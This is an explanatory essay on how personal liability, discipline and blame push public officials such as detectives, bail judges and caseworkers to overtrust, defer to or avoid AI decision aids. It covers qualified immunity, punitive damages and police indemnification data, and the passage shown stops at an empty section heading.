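# How personal liability for AI misuse shapes whether officials overtrust or avoid AI

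## When a public official acts on AI and someone is harmed

Police officers, judges, caseworkers and benefit managers increasingly see the output of an AI system when they decide individual cases. The output might be a risk score, a possible suspect or a drafted summary, and sometimes it is wrong. A person who spends a night in jail or loses a benefit as a result may want to hold someone responsible, and the obvious candidate is the frontline official, the public employee who decided the case. Personal liability means that this official, rather than the employer, is legally responsible for the harm. Economists, lawyers and psychologists study how the prospect of liability, discipline or public blame changes what officials do with AI. Fear of these consequences can lead an official to follow a doubtful output or to refuse to look at a good one.

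In a hypothetical case, a detective is investigating the robbery of a phone shop. The department's face recognition software compares a still from the shop's camera with a database of driving licence photos and returns one man as the most likely match. The detective doubts the match because the robber looks ten years younger than the man, whose licence gives an address two hours' drive away. The lieutenant has already seen the match and wants to know when the warrant application will be ready.

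The detective can follow the output and apply for the warrant, or override it by departing from the AI's recommendation. The detective can also wait and look for corroboration, which is evidence independent of the AI output that supports the same conclusion, such as phone records that place the man near the shop. Before any of this, the detective had to choose whether to run the search at all.

Each of these choices can go wrong. Following a false match puts an innocent man in jail. Overriding a correct one leaves a robber free, and the file shows that his name topped the results. A detective who never runs the search may miss a good lead, but that error has no obvious victim and probably leaves no record. Wrong overrides deserve as much attention as the other errors. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) examines judges who set bail, the terms on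 which an arrested person may leave jail before trial. When these judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and most chose their overrides no better than chance. A rule that only made officials afraid to follow AI would also harm people.

The official and the employer also make separate choices about AI. For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 practitioners and researchers in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. They distinguish an organisation's decision to acquire a tool, an individual's decision to consult it regularly, and reliance, the rate at which the individual replaces a first judgment with the tool's output. A detective can therefore leave software unused even after the police department buys it. Sixteen interviews cannot show how often that happens, but the considerations that Yu and colleagues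 drew from them include legal, professional and political liability.

### Mistaken trust and self-protection

Suppose the detective applies for the warrant and the match is false. One explanation is overtrust, which means relying on an AI output more than its accuracy and the other evidence justify. In that case, the detective believes the software is hardly ever wrong and dismisses any doubts.

Psychologists have long studied a related problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for evidence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 flight-simulator experiment in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. 75% of those pilots shut it down, compared with 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist. The paper distinguishes a weak form of the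 bias, in which the operator never checks the available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the operator knows of that evidence and follows the machine anyway.

It is less clear how well this describes public officials. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments, the last with civil servants, comparing advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert. According to the summary in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in any of the experiments, and the civil servants were less likely to. This is evidence against a particular tendency to overtrust algorithms, but people may still rely too heavily on advice from any source.

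The other explanation for the warrant is defensive deference, which means following an AI output because the official would face milder consequences if it proved wrong, whether or not they believe it. This detective still thinks the match is probably wrong, but an arrest based on the match is easier to explain to the lieutenant than a second robbery by a man the detective had decided to leave alone. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, formally model this idea by assuming that decision-makers bear an extra personal loss for mistakes they make by going against a recommendation. In their example, a judge privately believes a defendant is a lower risk than the algorithm indicates, but follows its advice to jail the defendant for fear of repercussions.

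Officials' habit of protecting themselves is older than AI. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration about defensive decisions, in which a manager knowingly passes over the best option for the organisation in favour of one that protects the manager. On average, respondents classed 2.5 of their ten most important decisions of the past year as defensive, and 80% admitted to at least one. These are self-reports from people who chose to answer, and Artinger and colleagues think the true figures are, if anything, higher.

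An outsider cannot tell the overtrusting detective from the defensive one by reading the case file, because both signed the same application. Learning how often the software picks the wrong person should change the overtrusting detective's belief, and therefore the decision. It would have little effect on the defensive detective, who already doubted the match. That detective might decide differently if the department changed how it treats people who override the software in good faith and turn out to be wrong.

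Penalties also work differently on the two. Someone convinced that the software is right does not expect to be penalized for following it, so a bigger threat may not produce much more checking. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, find a related result in a model with an AI maker and a paying user. If the user judges the AI's accuracy correctly, the best rule puts all of the liability on the user. If the user overestimates it, the user puts too little effort into judgment and the maker can profit from the mistake, so moving part of the liability to the maker can do better. They treat this bias as a misperception, distinct from unusual preferences, which the law has less reason to correct. A public official does not normally buy the software, so the result carries over only loosely, but it shows that the right rule depends on which problem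 the official has.

Measuring behaviour more precisely does not settle the matter by itself. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer in cases where it differs from the person's own:

γ = Pr(final choice = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ own answer)

Only disagreements count, because when a person and the AI agree, an observer can't tell whether the person relied on it. A person over-relies when γ is higher than a rational decision-maker would choose with the same information. Guo and colleagues divide the loss from bad decisions into the part caused by following the AI too often or too seldom and the part caused by following it in the wrong cases. This improves on counting errors because it can show whether better information about the AI or better reasons to use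 that information would help more. However, γ would be too high for both of our detectives.

To separate the motives, a researcher needs a situation in which the consequences of an error change but the information does not. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines one in Kentucky, where in June 2011 the state added explicit recommendations to the risk scores it already calculated for bail judges. The recommendations contained no new facts about any defendant, yet judges' decisions moved towards what was recommended, which fits a change in incentives better than a change in beliefs. Officials' attitudes towards an algorithm are a poor guide to whether they use it. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), a review of research on AI in government, reports that some bureaucrats use algorithms they have misgivings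 about, while others don't use algorithms they trust.

Officials can also protect themselves by avoiding AI. Avoidance here means declining to use or consult an AI tool, or to record its use, in order to limit personal exposure. It differs from disliking algorithms, because the official may think the tool is excellent. In *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), which reports clinicians' views on AI that prescribes drugs autonomously, one respondent wrote that if clinicians bore any responsibility, "then I would never want to use AI". *Explainability matters* (2025), an analysis of liability rules in healthcare, concludes that for someone who does consult the AI, following its recommendation looks legally safer. This is also a good reason not to consult it, because a clinician who never sees a recommendation avoids the legal risk of departing from it.

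Blame-shifting is attributing a harmful decision to the system, its vendor or another person to escape responsibility. It happens after the harm, but an official can prepare for it beforehand. Artinger and colleagues describe managers who hire a consulting firm after making up their minds, so that they can blame the firm if the plan fails. An official can keep an AI output on file for the same purpose, and it costs less than hiring a firm.

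### Who may have to answer, and by what route

The man in the invented case has spent a night in jail and wants redress. Most of the law on this subject comes from the United States, where his most likely route is a damages suit under Section 1983, a civil rights statute that lets people sue state and local officials personally for violating their federal rights. The detective can claim qualified immunity, which, as the Congressional Research Service's *Policing the Police* (2023) explains, bars damages against an official unless the conduct violated a clearly established federal right. Courts let the suit proceed only if the alleged facts amount to a violation and earlier decisions had put its illegality beyond debate.

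Courts apply the second test strictly. In *Zorn v. Linton* (2026), SCOTUSblog reported, the Supreme Court sided with an officer accused of using a wristlock on a passively resisting protester, after an appeals court had held that earlier law gave officers enough warning. The judge who signed the warrant has an even stronger defence, absolute immunity, which completely bars damages suits over certain functions, such as judging a case. It usually also covers prosecutors acting in their official duties.

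State law allows a second kind of suit, for negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. Some states protect public employees from these suits unless they commit gross negligence, an extreme departure from reasonable care. *Gross Negligence*, a Massachusetts jury instruction, treats the difference between the two as a matter of degree. In Michigan, public employees keep their immunity only if, among other requirements, their conduct falls short of gross negligence, according to an appeal opinion from the Michigan Courts (2023). The Michigan Legislature's *MCL 691.1407* defines gross negligence as conduct "so reckless as to demonstrate a substantial lack of concern" about injury. A Michigan detective who skipped one check might therefore be negligent but still immune from suit.

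If the man wins, the court awards compensation. It may add punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith v. Wade* allows juries to award them under Section 1983 for evil intent or for reckless or callous indifference to federal rights. The detective usually won't pay personally, because American police officers' employers normally pay settlements and judgments against them, a practice called indemnification.

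The lieutenant who pressed for the warrant may also be liable, but under Section 1983 only for the lieutenant's own conduct, not simply for being in charge. The Congressional Research Service notes that a local government is not liable under Section 1983 for an injury that its employees alone inflicted, so to hold the city liable, the man would have to trace the arrest to one of the city's own policies or customs.

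Ordinary negligence law more readily extends responsibility beyond the individual. Colorado Lawyer's *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (2026) argues that an organisation which selects a system, sets its parameters and builds it into daily work remains responsible for the foreseeable results. The article imagines a health insurer whose busy claims staff may ignore the AI's warning flags only if they write up their reasons. The insurer calls the tool advisory, but the extra work discourages staff from overriding it and so creates the defensive deference described above. The argument is strongest for private firms, since public agencies often have immunities of their own. An injured person might also claim against the vendor that the software was a defective product. The European Union revised its Product Liability Directive in October 2024 to cover software, as Obidzinski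 and Oytana note.

Besides a damages suit, the detective can be held responsible in three other ways. The department can impose discipline ranging from a reprimand to dismissal. A prosecutor can bring a criminal charge, though usually only for something worse than carelessness, such as a deliberate lie in the sworn warrant application. The press, the public or a political opponent can also blame the detective by name.

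An official's legal liability, the money they actually pay and the penalty they fear are separate, and one can be large while another is close to zero. For example, nobody can sue elected judges for damages over a bail decision. Yet *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* finds that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed, so there is little sign that electoral pressure made the judges better at using the algorithm.

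### From scoring formulas to language models

"AI" here covers tools that vary widely in complexity. The Public Safety Assessment, one of the simplest, adds whole-number weights for nine risk factors to estimate whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Colossus, a program that many American insurers adopted around 2000 to value injury claims, applied fixed rules and did not learn from experience. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare recipients' supposed debts by averaging their income, and courts found it unlawful. COMPAS, another tool for assessing defendants, takes hundreds of inputs, and Albright describes it as a black box. Face recognition systems and language models are more complex still.

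Some of these tools predict what will happen, and others recommend what to do about it. The same 30% risk of a missed court date could support release or detention, depending on the threshold someone has set. A face match is closer to a prediction, since it estimates who a person is, not whether to seek a warrant. But McLaughlin and Spiess point out that people can read a recommendation into a bare score, as when a doctor takes a high risk of disease as advice to order a test. A lieutenant waiting for a warrant application has plainly done the same with a face match.

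Much of the best evidence comes from older scoring tools, especially those used in bail decisions. These tools apply one formula to thousands of cases, and court records show what the judge decided, so Albright could reconstruct the scores behind past decisions and compare cases on either side of a cut-off. Comparable studies of officials who use face recognition or language models are scarce. The motive for defensive deference probably applies to the newer tools too, because it depends on what happens to an official after a mistake, not on how the software reached its answer. But the effect may differ in size, because a supervisor can easily see that a judge departed from a recommendation to release, while a caseworker who edits a language model's draft may leave no clear record of which advice they followed and which they overrode.

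## How the threat of a personal penalty changes the choice to use, follow or override AI

Economists usually expect liability to improve behaviour. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) sets out the standard case, in which a driver who must pay for all the harm from an accident takes a further precaution whenever it costs less than the harm it would prevent, which is also what society would want. A negligence rule leads to the same level of care if courts set the standard correctly, because a driver who meets it avoids liability. A driver who pays for all the harm also chooses correctly how often to drive, because the driver gets the benefit of each trip and bears its full cost.

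Officials do not benefit in this way. A detective who arrests the right robber gets no share of the money this saves the next shop. If the detective had to pay for every wrongful arrest, they would risk their own money for hardly any personal gain, and would make too few arrests.

### Why liability might make officials too cautious

*Civil Liability of Government Officers* (Mashaw, 1978) applied this argument to government employees. Negligence would cost an official money directly, and the injured person would have every reason to pursue a claim. Good judgment would bring at best slightly more pay, status or freedom later, because agencies are bad at noticing and rewarding efficient work. Mashaw therefore expected officials who faced damages to become rigid, demand too much information and pass decisions on to others. Officials can pass a decision on more easily to an AI, because no other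 person has to agree to take it.

This worry dates back to at least 1949, when Judge Learned Hand, quoted by Mashaw, defended immunity on the ground that the risk of a trial would "dampen the ardor of all but the most resolute, or the most irresponsible". Epstein gives a medical parallel in *Private-Law Models for Official Immunity*. A physician who saves a hundred lives and negligently loses one ends up poorer if the damages reflect all of the harm and the fees reflect little of the good.

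Mashaw doubted that this settled the matter. A General Motors employee also gains little personally from a good decision, yet has no legal immunity. Mashaw argued that an injured customer will sue General Motors, whereas someone injured by a government employee may be able to sue only the employee, because sovereign immunity can shield the government from suit. He suspected that sovereign immunity was "the real culprit". If the state bought insurance for its officials, their incentives could match those of private employees. Raising salaries instead would attract people who mind risk less, but they would still have a reason to be overcautious.

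In *Enterprise Liability, Public and Private*, Baxter argued that nobody can judge an official's liability without knowing whether the employer is also liable. He thought employees were "too responsive" to personal liability because they weigh a threat to their own savings against benefits that go to other people. As evidence, he noted that companies and governments could legally recover their losses from the employee at fault but almost never sued to do so. That fits his view, but employers might also choose not to sue because the employee couldn't pay.

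Mashaw had suggested a milder penalty, in which a careless official would give up part of their salary to the injured person. Epstein replied that nobody could work out the right percentage and that few victims would sue for so little. He preferred absolute immunity for most officials whose job is to exercise discretion, such as one who refuses to license a drug. Officials who do what a private person might do, such as treating a patient, would get no special immunity. He admitted that police officers were exceptionally hard to classify.

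In *Official Liability and Its Less Legalistic Alternatives*, the economist Olson saw some case for letting people sue officials. Agencies produce things like public safety, which can't be counted like factory output, so supervisors know little about how well their staff perform. Lawsuits by injured people reveal some of this information at no extra cost. But a court would also need to know what the official could have achieved. Olson imagined a robbery victim suing the local police officer for inadequate protection, and could not see how a trial would establish how many robberies a good officer would have prevented. An AI recommendation on file seems to provide the missing benchmark, because a court or supervisor can compare it with what the official did, even if the recommendation was never a sound standard.

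None of the four measured how officials respond to the threat of a suit, and Epstein called the question of incentives empirical. The argument also does not depend on lawsuits. Gersen and Stephenson (2014), in *Over-Accountability*, describe situations in which a well-meaning official who wants to keep a job or a reputation makes worse decisions than one who answers to nobody.

The main example is a US Secretary of Transportation who must decide whether to require rear-view cameras in cars. The President thinks there is an even chance that the cameras are worthwhile, and an even chance that the car industry has captured the Secretary. A captured Secretary never requires cameras. If a public-spirited Secretary always made the right choice, the President would know that any Secretary who required cameras was public-spirited, and would think it two-thirds likely that one who didn't was captured.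 A public-spirited Secretary who badly wants to stay in office will therefore require cameras even when they aren't worthwhile. The share of right decisions then falls from 75% to 50%, even though everyone acts rationally.

In a variation of the model, politicians differ in competence, which is closer to the situation of an official with an AI output. Voters think the popular policy has a 60% chance of being right. Half of all politicians are experts who always know the right policy, and the others judge correctly 75% of the time. If every politician chose the policy they thought was right, voters would raise their estimate that a politician was an expert from 50% to 52% after a popular choice and lower it to 47% after an unpopular one. A non-expert who is 67% sure that the unpopular policy is right may therefore choose the popular one to look more competent. Similarly, a supervisor who believes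 that the software is usually right could think an official who overrides it is less likely to be competent. The gap between 52% and 47% is small, though, so it would sway only officials who care a great deal about their reputation.

### Harm from acting and harm from failing to act

An official who fears a lawsuit also has to consider which errors are likely to lead to one. Mashaw pointed out that it is usually easier to sue over harmful action than over harmful inaction. If an inspector wrongly stops production at a drug factory, the owner can point to the decision and the lost profits. If the inspector misses a problem, a patient who takes a contaminated drug must show that a proper inspection would have prevented the harm. Sometimes the imbalance instead encourages officials to refuse approval. Patients might sue over a vaccine batch that an official negligently approved, but those who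 never receive a useful drug because an official wrongly rejected it have almost no claim. Epstein doubted that problems of proof would block such suits, since courts already let juries decide complicated questions of causation in other fields.

Claims under the federal Constitution faced a more basic obstacle. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County Department of Social Services* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Due Process Clause limits what the state itself may do and does not generally oblige it to protect people from private violence. The case concerned Joshua DeShaney, a Wisconsin boy whose father abused him. In January 1983 the county briefly placed Joshua in a hospital's custody, then returned him to his father. Over the following months a caseworker recorded suspicious injuries and her belief that someone in the home was hurting him, but did nothing more. In March 1984 his father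 beat Joshua, then four, so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Court recognised a duty towards people whom the state holds in custody, and it left open whether Wisconsin's negligence law required more.

Suppose a caseworker in a similar case has an AI risk score. If the caseworker follows a high score that is wrong and removes the child, the state itself has separated a family, and the parents can at least argue that this violated their rights. If the caseworker overrides a high score that is right and leaves the child at home, *DeShaney* will usually defeat a federal claim. The law of damages therefore gives the caseworker some reason to override high scores. Fear of public blame may be a stronger reason to follow them, because after a child's death a reporter or an inquiry can find the score in the file.

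Bail judges face unequal risks too, despite their immunity from damages. McLaughlin and Spiess observe that a judge who jails a harmless defendant may never face scrutiny, because nobody sees how the defendant would have behaved if released. A crime committed by a released defendant is much easier to notice.

### An illustrative model

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how these unequal risks affect decisions. It covers cases in which the official and the AI disagree and one of them is wrong. In the model, p is the official's estimate of the probability that the AI is wrong, qF is the chance of a penalty for an error made by following the AI, and qO is the chance of a penalty for an error made by overriding it. The penalty might be a damages award, a reprimand or a hostile headline, and it is equally severe in both cases.

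An official who follows the AI makes an error with probability p, so the overall chance of a penalty is p × qF. An official who overrides it makes an error with probability 1 − p, and the overall chance of a penalty is (1 − p) × qO. Someone who cares only about avoiding penalties therefore follows the AI when

p < qO / (qF + qO)

If qF and qO are equal, the threshold is 50%, and the official chooses the answer that seems more likely to be right. The public would want the same if both kinds of error do equal harm.

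If qF is 0.1 and qO is 0.4, the threshold rises to 80%, so the official defers to the AI unless more than 80% sure that it is wrong. An official who is 60% sure has a 6% chance of a penalty from following and a 16% chance from overriding. Defensive deference occurs here because following is safer for the official even though the AI is probably wrong.

If we swap the two values, the threshold falls to 20%. An official who sees a 30% chance that the AI is wrong then overrides its output, even though it is probably right, because following it carries a 12% chance of a penalty and overriding it carries a 7% chance.

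Only the ratio of qF to qO matters here. If a legislature doubled both, officials would suffer more penalties, but the threshold would not change. Making the penalty for wrong overrides four times as severe has the same effect as making it four times as likely. In this model, tougher liability therefore reduces defensive deference only if it falls more heavily on errors made by following the AI. Researchers have begun using mock jurors to test which error people judge more harshly.

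The discussion so far assumes that the official has already seen the AI's output. Officials who are free not to look at it can also protect themselves by not looking. Suppose that an official decides 1,000 cases and that a good AI tool would agree in 900 of them, including 18 in which both are wrong. In the other 100, the official is wrong 70 times and the AI 30 times, but the official can't tell who is wrong in any given case. Working alone, the official makes 18 + 70 = 88 errors. Following the AI in every disagreement reduces this to 18 + 30 = 48.

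The department penalises one in ten ordinary errors but three in ten errors that come from following a disputed AI output, perhaps because the file shows that the official had doubts. An official who works alone makes 88 errors and can expect 8.8 penalties. An official who uses the tool can expect 1.8 penalties for the 18 shared errors and 9 for the 30 disputed ones, or 10.8 in total. Using the tool therefore exposes the official to two more penalties, even though it prevents 40 errors.

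To find the break-even point, let r be the share of disputed errors that the department penalises:

1.8 + 30r = 8.8, so r = 7/30, or about 23%

Above that rate, a self-protective official avoids the better tool. Consulting the AI and then overriding it does not remove the risk of a penalty if wrong overrides also draw scrutiny. The table adds that option, with penalties for four in ten wrong overrides.

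| What the official does | Errors in 1,000 cases | Expected penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Decides without the AI | 88 | 8.8 |
| Consults the AI and follows it in every disagreement | 48 | 10.8 |
| Consults the AI and overrides it in every disagreement | 88 | 29.8 |

With these numbers, the same person would avoid the AI if its use were optional and defer to it if the department required officials to consult it. The same fear of a penalty could therefore lead one office to leave its software unused and another to accept almost everything it produced.

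Avoiding the AI is better for the official only because the department treats an error made without it as an ordinary one. If the department penalised more than about 12% of those errors, instead of 10%, the official would do better to use the AI.

### When a recommendation changes preferences

McLaughlin and Spiess develop the idea of defensive deference in a fuller model, whose decision-maker also cares about getting the case right. Their judge wants to release defendants who will behave and jail those who will not. Let c1 be the cost of jailing someone who would have behaved, c2 the cost of releasing someone who then misbehaves, and d the judge's extra personal loss if the algorithm had advised against that release. Without a recommendation, the judge releases a defendant whose probability of misconduct is at most

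c1 / (c1 + c2)

When the algorithm recommends jail, the limit becomes

c1 / (c1 + c2 + d)

If c1 and c2 are both 1, the judge normally accepts a risk of up to 50%. An extra loss of 2 lowers the limit to 25%.

A recommendation thus affects the judge's beliefs and preferences separately. It may contain information about the defendant that should change the judge's estimate of the risk. It also changes how much risk the judge is willing to accept, which no fact about the defendant justifies. Albright's Kentucky study is relevant to this second effect.

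In McLaughlin and Spiess's simplest example, the judge and the algorithm each receive a random number between 0 and 1, and the defendant misbehaves if the two numbers add up to at least 1. The judge sees only their own number and the algorithm's recommendation, which is to jail the defendant if the algorithm's number is above 0.5. With both ordinary losses set at 1, a judge who faces no extra loss would release a defendant against this advice if the judge's number was 0.25 or lower. An extra loss of 2 lowers that threshold to 0.125. One in eight of the defendants whom the algorithm recommends jailing therefore go to jail only because of the judge's extra loss, and five in eight of these additional jailed defendants would have behaved.

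McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, as the extra loss grows, the judge follows recommendations at least as often, while the decisions get no better and often get worse. The judge acts less on their own information, which may include something important that the algorithm lacks. In some settings, any recommendation leads to worse decisions than none. This can't happen to a judge who faces no extra loss and understands the recommendation correctly, because that judge can use the information in it and otherwise ignore it. Fear of the extra loss matters most in difficult cases, because a judge who is certain how a defendant will behave can depart from the advice without risking an error.

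The proposed remedies involve giving judges less advice. The designer could have the system recommend jail less often, add a neutral "don't know" or withhold risk scores in borderline cases. Withholding scores works less well if the judge takes a missing score as a warning.

These results assume that the judge and the designer agree on how bad each error is. If a judge already jails too few or too many people, pressure to follow the algorithm could improve decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a burden that falls on every override, whether or not the override proves correct. A decision-maker facing it may follow advice even when certain that the advice is wrong. One example is the write-up requirement at the imagined insurer in the Colorado Lawyer article.

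### What the illustrative model leaves out

Few officials care only about penalties. Suppose any error also weighs on the official's conscience as heavily as half a penalty. With qF at 0.1 and qO at 0.4, the threshold for following the AI falls from 80% to (0.4 + 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.4 + 1), or 60%. A stronger conscience would bring it closer to 50%.

Workload can lead people to defer to AI even when they don't fear blame. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who gains a reward for a correct decision, suffers a penalty for a wrong one and must make an effort to solve the problem independently. If the burden of that effort equals a tenth of the reward and penalty combined, someone who would be right 85% of the time does better to accept an AI that is right 80% of the time. If liability increases the penalty for every error, independent thought becomes more worthwhile, but the threshold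 for defensive deference would stay the same.

Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, is harder to distinguish from fear of a penalty. McLaughlin and Spiess show that a loss-averse judge who treats the recommended action as the normal one makes the same decisions as a judge who faces an extra personal loss. If losses count double, the extra loss equals the ordinary loss from the error. Judges who follow recommendations too often may therefore be loss-averse rather than afraid of being sued or blamed.

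Officials may also misjudge the risks. An overtrusting detective puts p close to zero, so follows the AI at almost any threshold. Another detective may believe that half of all mistaken arrests lead to a ruinous judgment when hardly any do. The decision depends on what the detective believes, so a new law that protects the detective will make no difference until the detective hears about it and believes it.

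## What a lawsuit costs the official in practice

Police officers in the United States almost never pay for a lawsuit themselves, but a detective who thinks they could lose their house over a mistaken arrest has good reason to be wary of AI. To see why officers rarely pay, suppose the man from the phone shop case sues the detective who applied for the warrant.

The man's lawyer files a complaint under Section 1983, which Congress passed in 1871 in response to the treatment of Black Americans after the Civil War. It was unclear whether the statute covered officials who broke their own state's law while doing their jobs until the Supreme Court held in 1961 that it did. A city is not liable merely because it employs the official, so the individual official is often the only defendant, as Mandery noted in *Qualified Immunity or Absolute Impunity?* (1994). The complaint therefore names the detective,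 even if the man mainly wants the city's money.

Schwartz (2014) cites evidence in *Police Indemnification* that only about 1% of people who believe the police mistreated them take legal action.

The detective rarely pays for a lawyer, because the city or the police union almost always provides one. The lawyer asks the judge to dismiss the case on grounds of qualified immunity. If the judge refuses, the detective may have to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. The two sides then settle, or a jury reaches a verdict. Some cities decide at the start whether to indemnify the officer, while others wait until the case is over.

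### Why courts created the immunity defence

The modern form of qualified immunity comes from *Harlow v. Fitzgerald* (1982), a suit against aides to President Nixon. The Supreme Court listed the harms of letting people sue officials: the expense of litigation, the diversion of officials' energy from public business and the risk that able people would refuse public office. It also repeated Learned Hand's warning that fear of being sued would make officials timid. In an earlier case, the Court had described how a police officer could be charged with neglecting their duty for failing to make a justified arrest, or sued for damages for making it.

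Before *Harlow*, officials who claimed immunity had to show that they had acted reasonably and in good faith. The Court dropped the good-faith requirement because finding out what an official had believed could mean questioning the official and their colleagues at length. Mandery notes that the defence can therefore protect someone who knowingly violated a person's rights. A detective who trusted a face match will also usually have the same immunity as one who privately doubted it, provided they knew the same facts.

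A right normally counts as clearly established only if a higher court has already ruled on similar conduct or many courts agree about it. Since 2009, judges have been free to grant immunity without deciding whether the official violated the Constitution. Mandery had already criticised this practice in 1994 because it leaves the law unsettled, so the next official who does the same thing can claim immunity too. The problem is likely to be worse for AI because the technology is new and there are few earlier rulings on it.

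Schwartz found that the Court had supported its predictions that liability would make officials timid with legal opinions, treatises and law review articles, but no empirical studies. In *Anderson v. Creighton* (1987), the Court considered whether indemnification made immunity unnecessary, but said nobody had shown that indemnification was certain and widespread enough to justify reconsidering the rule. There were no national figures on indemnification at the time.

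### Punitive damages against officials but not cities

Punitive damages are the part of an award that the law most clearly intends the individual to pay. In *Smith v. Wade* (1983), a guard at a Missouri reformatory had put a young prisoner in a cell with inmates who then beat and sexually assaulted him. The jury awarded $25,000 in compensation and $5,000 in punitive damages. The guard argued that punitive damages required actual malice, but the Supreme Court held that reckless or callous indifference to the prisoner's federal rights was enough.

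An official's beliefs matter more for punitive damages than for immunity. A jury could find a detective recklessly indifferent if he knew that the robber looked ten years younger than the suspect and ignored it, but a detective who sincerely trusted the software might seem merely careless. In theory, punitive damages should therefore especially discourage defensive deference, because they penalise officials who follow an output despite serious doubts. They might also discourage officials from writing those doubts down.

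Cities, unlike their officials, cannot be made to pay punitive damages under Section 1983. The Supreme Court ruled this in *City of Newport v. Fact Concerts* (1981), after a jury awarded $200,000 in punitive damages against Newport, Rhode Island, for cancelling a concert licence. The Court thought it unjust to punish taxpayers who had done nothing wrong, and it doubted that large awards against a city would deter the people who ran it. It expected an award against the offending official, based on that person's own finances, to be a better deterrent.

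An example with invented numbers shows how this gap could affect incentives. A city is considering a rule that detectives must find corroboration before they seek a warrant based on a face match. Each year, the rule would cost $130,000 in staff time and prevent one successful lawsuit, in which the jury would award $100,000 in compensation and $60,000 in punitive damages. If the city expects to pay only the compensation, it saves $30,000 a year by rejecting the rule. Having to pay the punitive damages as well would make adopting the rule $30,000 a year cheaper than rejecting it.

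The detective, who neither bought the software nor sets the department's rules, risks $60,000 that the city does not. This gives the detective a strong reason to look for corroboration without being told to, but an equally strong reason to stop using the software.

Spending $130,000 to prevent $100,000 of harm may be less wasteful than it looks, because the award covers only the harm to the person who sued. If most victims never sue, the rule might prevent far more harm than the city's legal bills reflect. Schwartz notes that the federal judge Guido Calabresi made a similar argument in 2000 for allowing punitive damages against cities.

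### Who writes the cheque

These predictions assume that officials pay the punitive damages awarded against them. To find out whether they do, Schwartz asked the 70 largest American law enforcement agencies and 70 randomly chosen smaller ones about cases closed between 2006 and 2011. She obtained usable information on 44 large agencies and 37 smaller ones, which together employed almost a fifth of the country's police officers.

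In the 44 large jurisdictions, people who sued over civil rights violations received more than $730 million in about 9,225 cases. Governments paid about 99.98% of the money, and officers contributed in 0.41% of the cases. In the 37 smaller jurisdictions, no officer contributed anything. Schwartz could confirm contributions from officers in only three cities:

| Police department | Cases with an officer's contribution | Total required from officers | Share of the department's civil rights payments |
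|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | 34 | $114,000 | 0.03% |
| Cleveland | 2 | $37,000 | About 1% |
| Los Angeles | 1 | $300 (never paid) | 0.0008% |

Officials in Jacksonville and Illinois each recalled one more case in which an officer may have paid. The median contribution by an officer was $2,250, and the largest was $25,000. Schwartz calculated that only about one in 308 New York officers would have to pay anything during twenty years of service.

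Juries awarded $9.3 million in punitive damages across 20 of the cases. Judges reduced the total to just under $4 million, and no officer paid any of it. The only award that a government left an officer to pay was the $300 in Los Angeles, for handcuffing a woman so tightly that it damaged her nerves. Her lawyer offered to drop the $300 if the department improved its handcuff training. The city's lawyer refused, but nobody collected the money.

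Some of these governments had rules against paying punitive damages for their employees. Las Vegas barred indemnification for wanton and malicious conduct. A jury there awarded $175,000 in compensation and $5,000 in punitive damages against an officer, and an appeals court upheld both. The two sides then settled for $400,000, and Las Vegas paid it all. El Paso told Schwartz that it never indemnified officers, but it spent $279,000 settling 16 cases against them. Its lawyers reasoned that a small settlement cost less than continuing to defend the officer.

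Even criminal convictions seldom changed who paid. Atlanta officers illegally raided the home of 92-year-old Kathryn Johnston, shot her dead and planted marijuana there. Three of them went to federal prison, and the criminal court ordered them to pay $8,180 for her burial. The city paid the entire $4.9 million settlement with her estate.

At least 19 of the 44 large jurisdictions in Schwartz's study kept no formal record of indemnification decisions and answered from memory, and she had to estimate some of the totals. She argues that staff would remember something as unusual as an officer paying, and that only an error of tenfold or more would affect her conclusion. It is less clear how far her result extends beyond the police. Caseworkers and benefit managers can also claim qualified immunity, and the magazine Reason describes an Institute for Justice analysis of 5,526 federal appeals that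 found the defence reaches well beyond claims of police brutality. But Schwartz's figures do not show how often governments pay for these other employees.

A refusal to indemnify can also leave officers owing much more than the amounts in the table. Los Angeles County declined to pay a $405,000 jury award to a jail inmate whom three of its deputies had assaulted. The award was more than twice what all the officers in the study had to contribute combined, but the case falls outside the study because it was still open in 2011.

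*How Governments Pay* (2016), Schwartz's later study of where the governments' money came from, found that law enforcement agencies contributed in some way to settlements, judgments or insurance premiums in 50 of 100 jurisdictions. Some of these agencies still felt little effect, because the city gave them a separate allowance for lawsuits and covered any excess. Small agencies were more vulnerable. After a run of claims, an insurer could demand changes in policy or personnel, and some agencies that did not comply lost their insurance and closed. An officer in a small town could therefore lose a job over a lawsuit without paying any of the damages.

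In *Discussion* (1978), the record of a seminar on officials' liability, Mashaw described a small Kansas town whose managers found that insurance against Section 1983 claims would cost more than the town's entire budget. They dissolved the town and took up a collection to keep the street lights on.

### Whether officials fear lawsuits anyway

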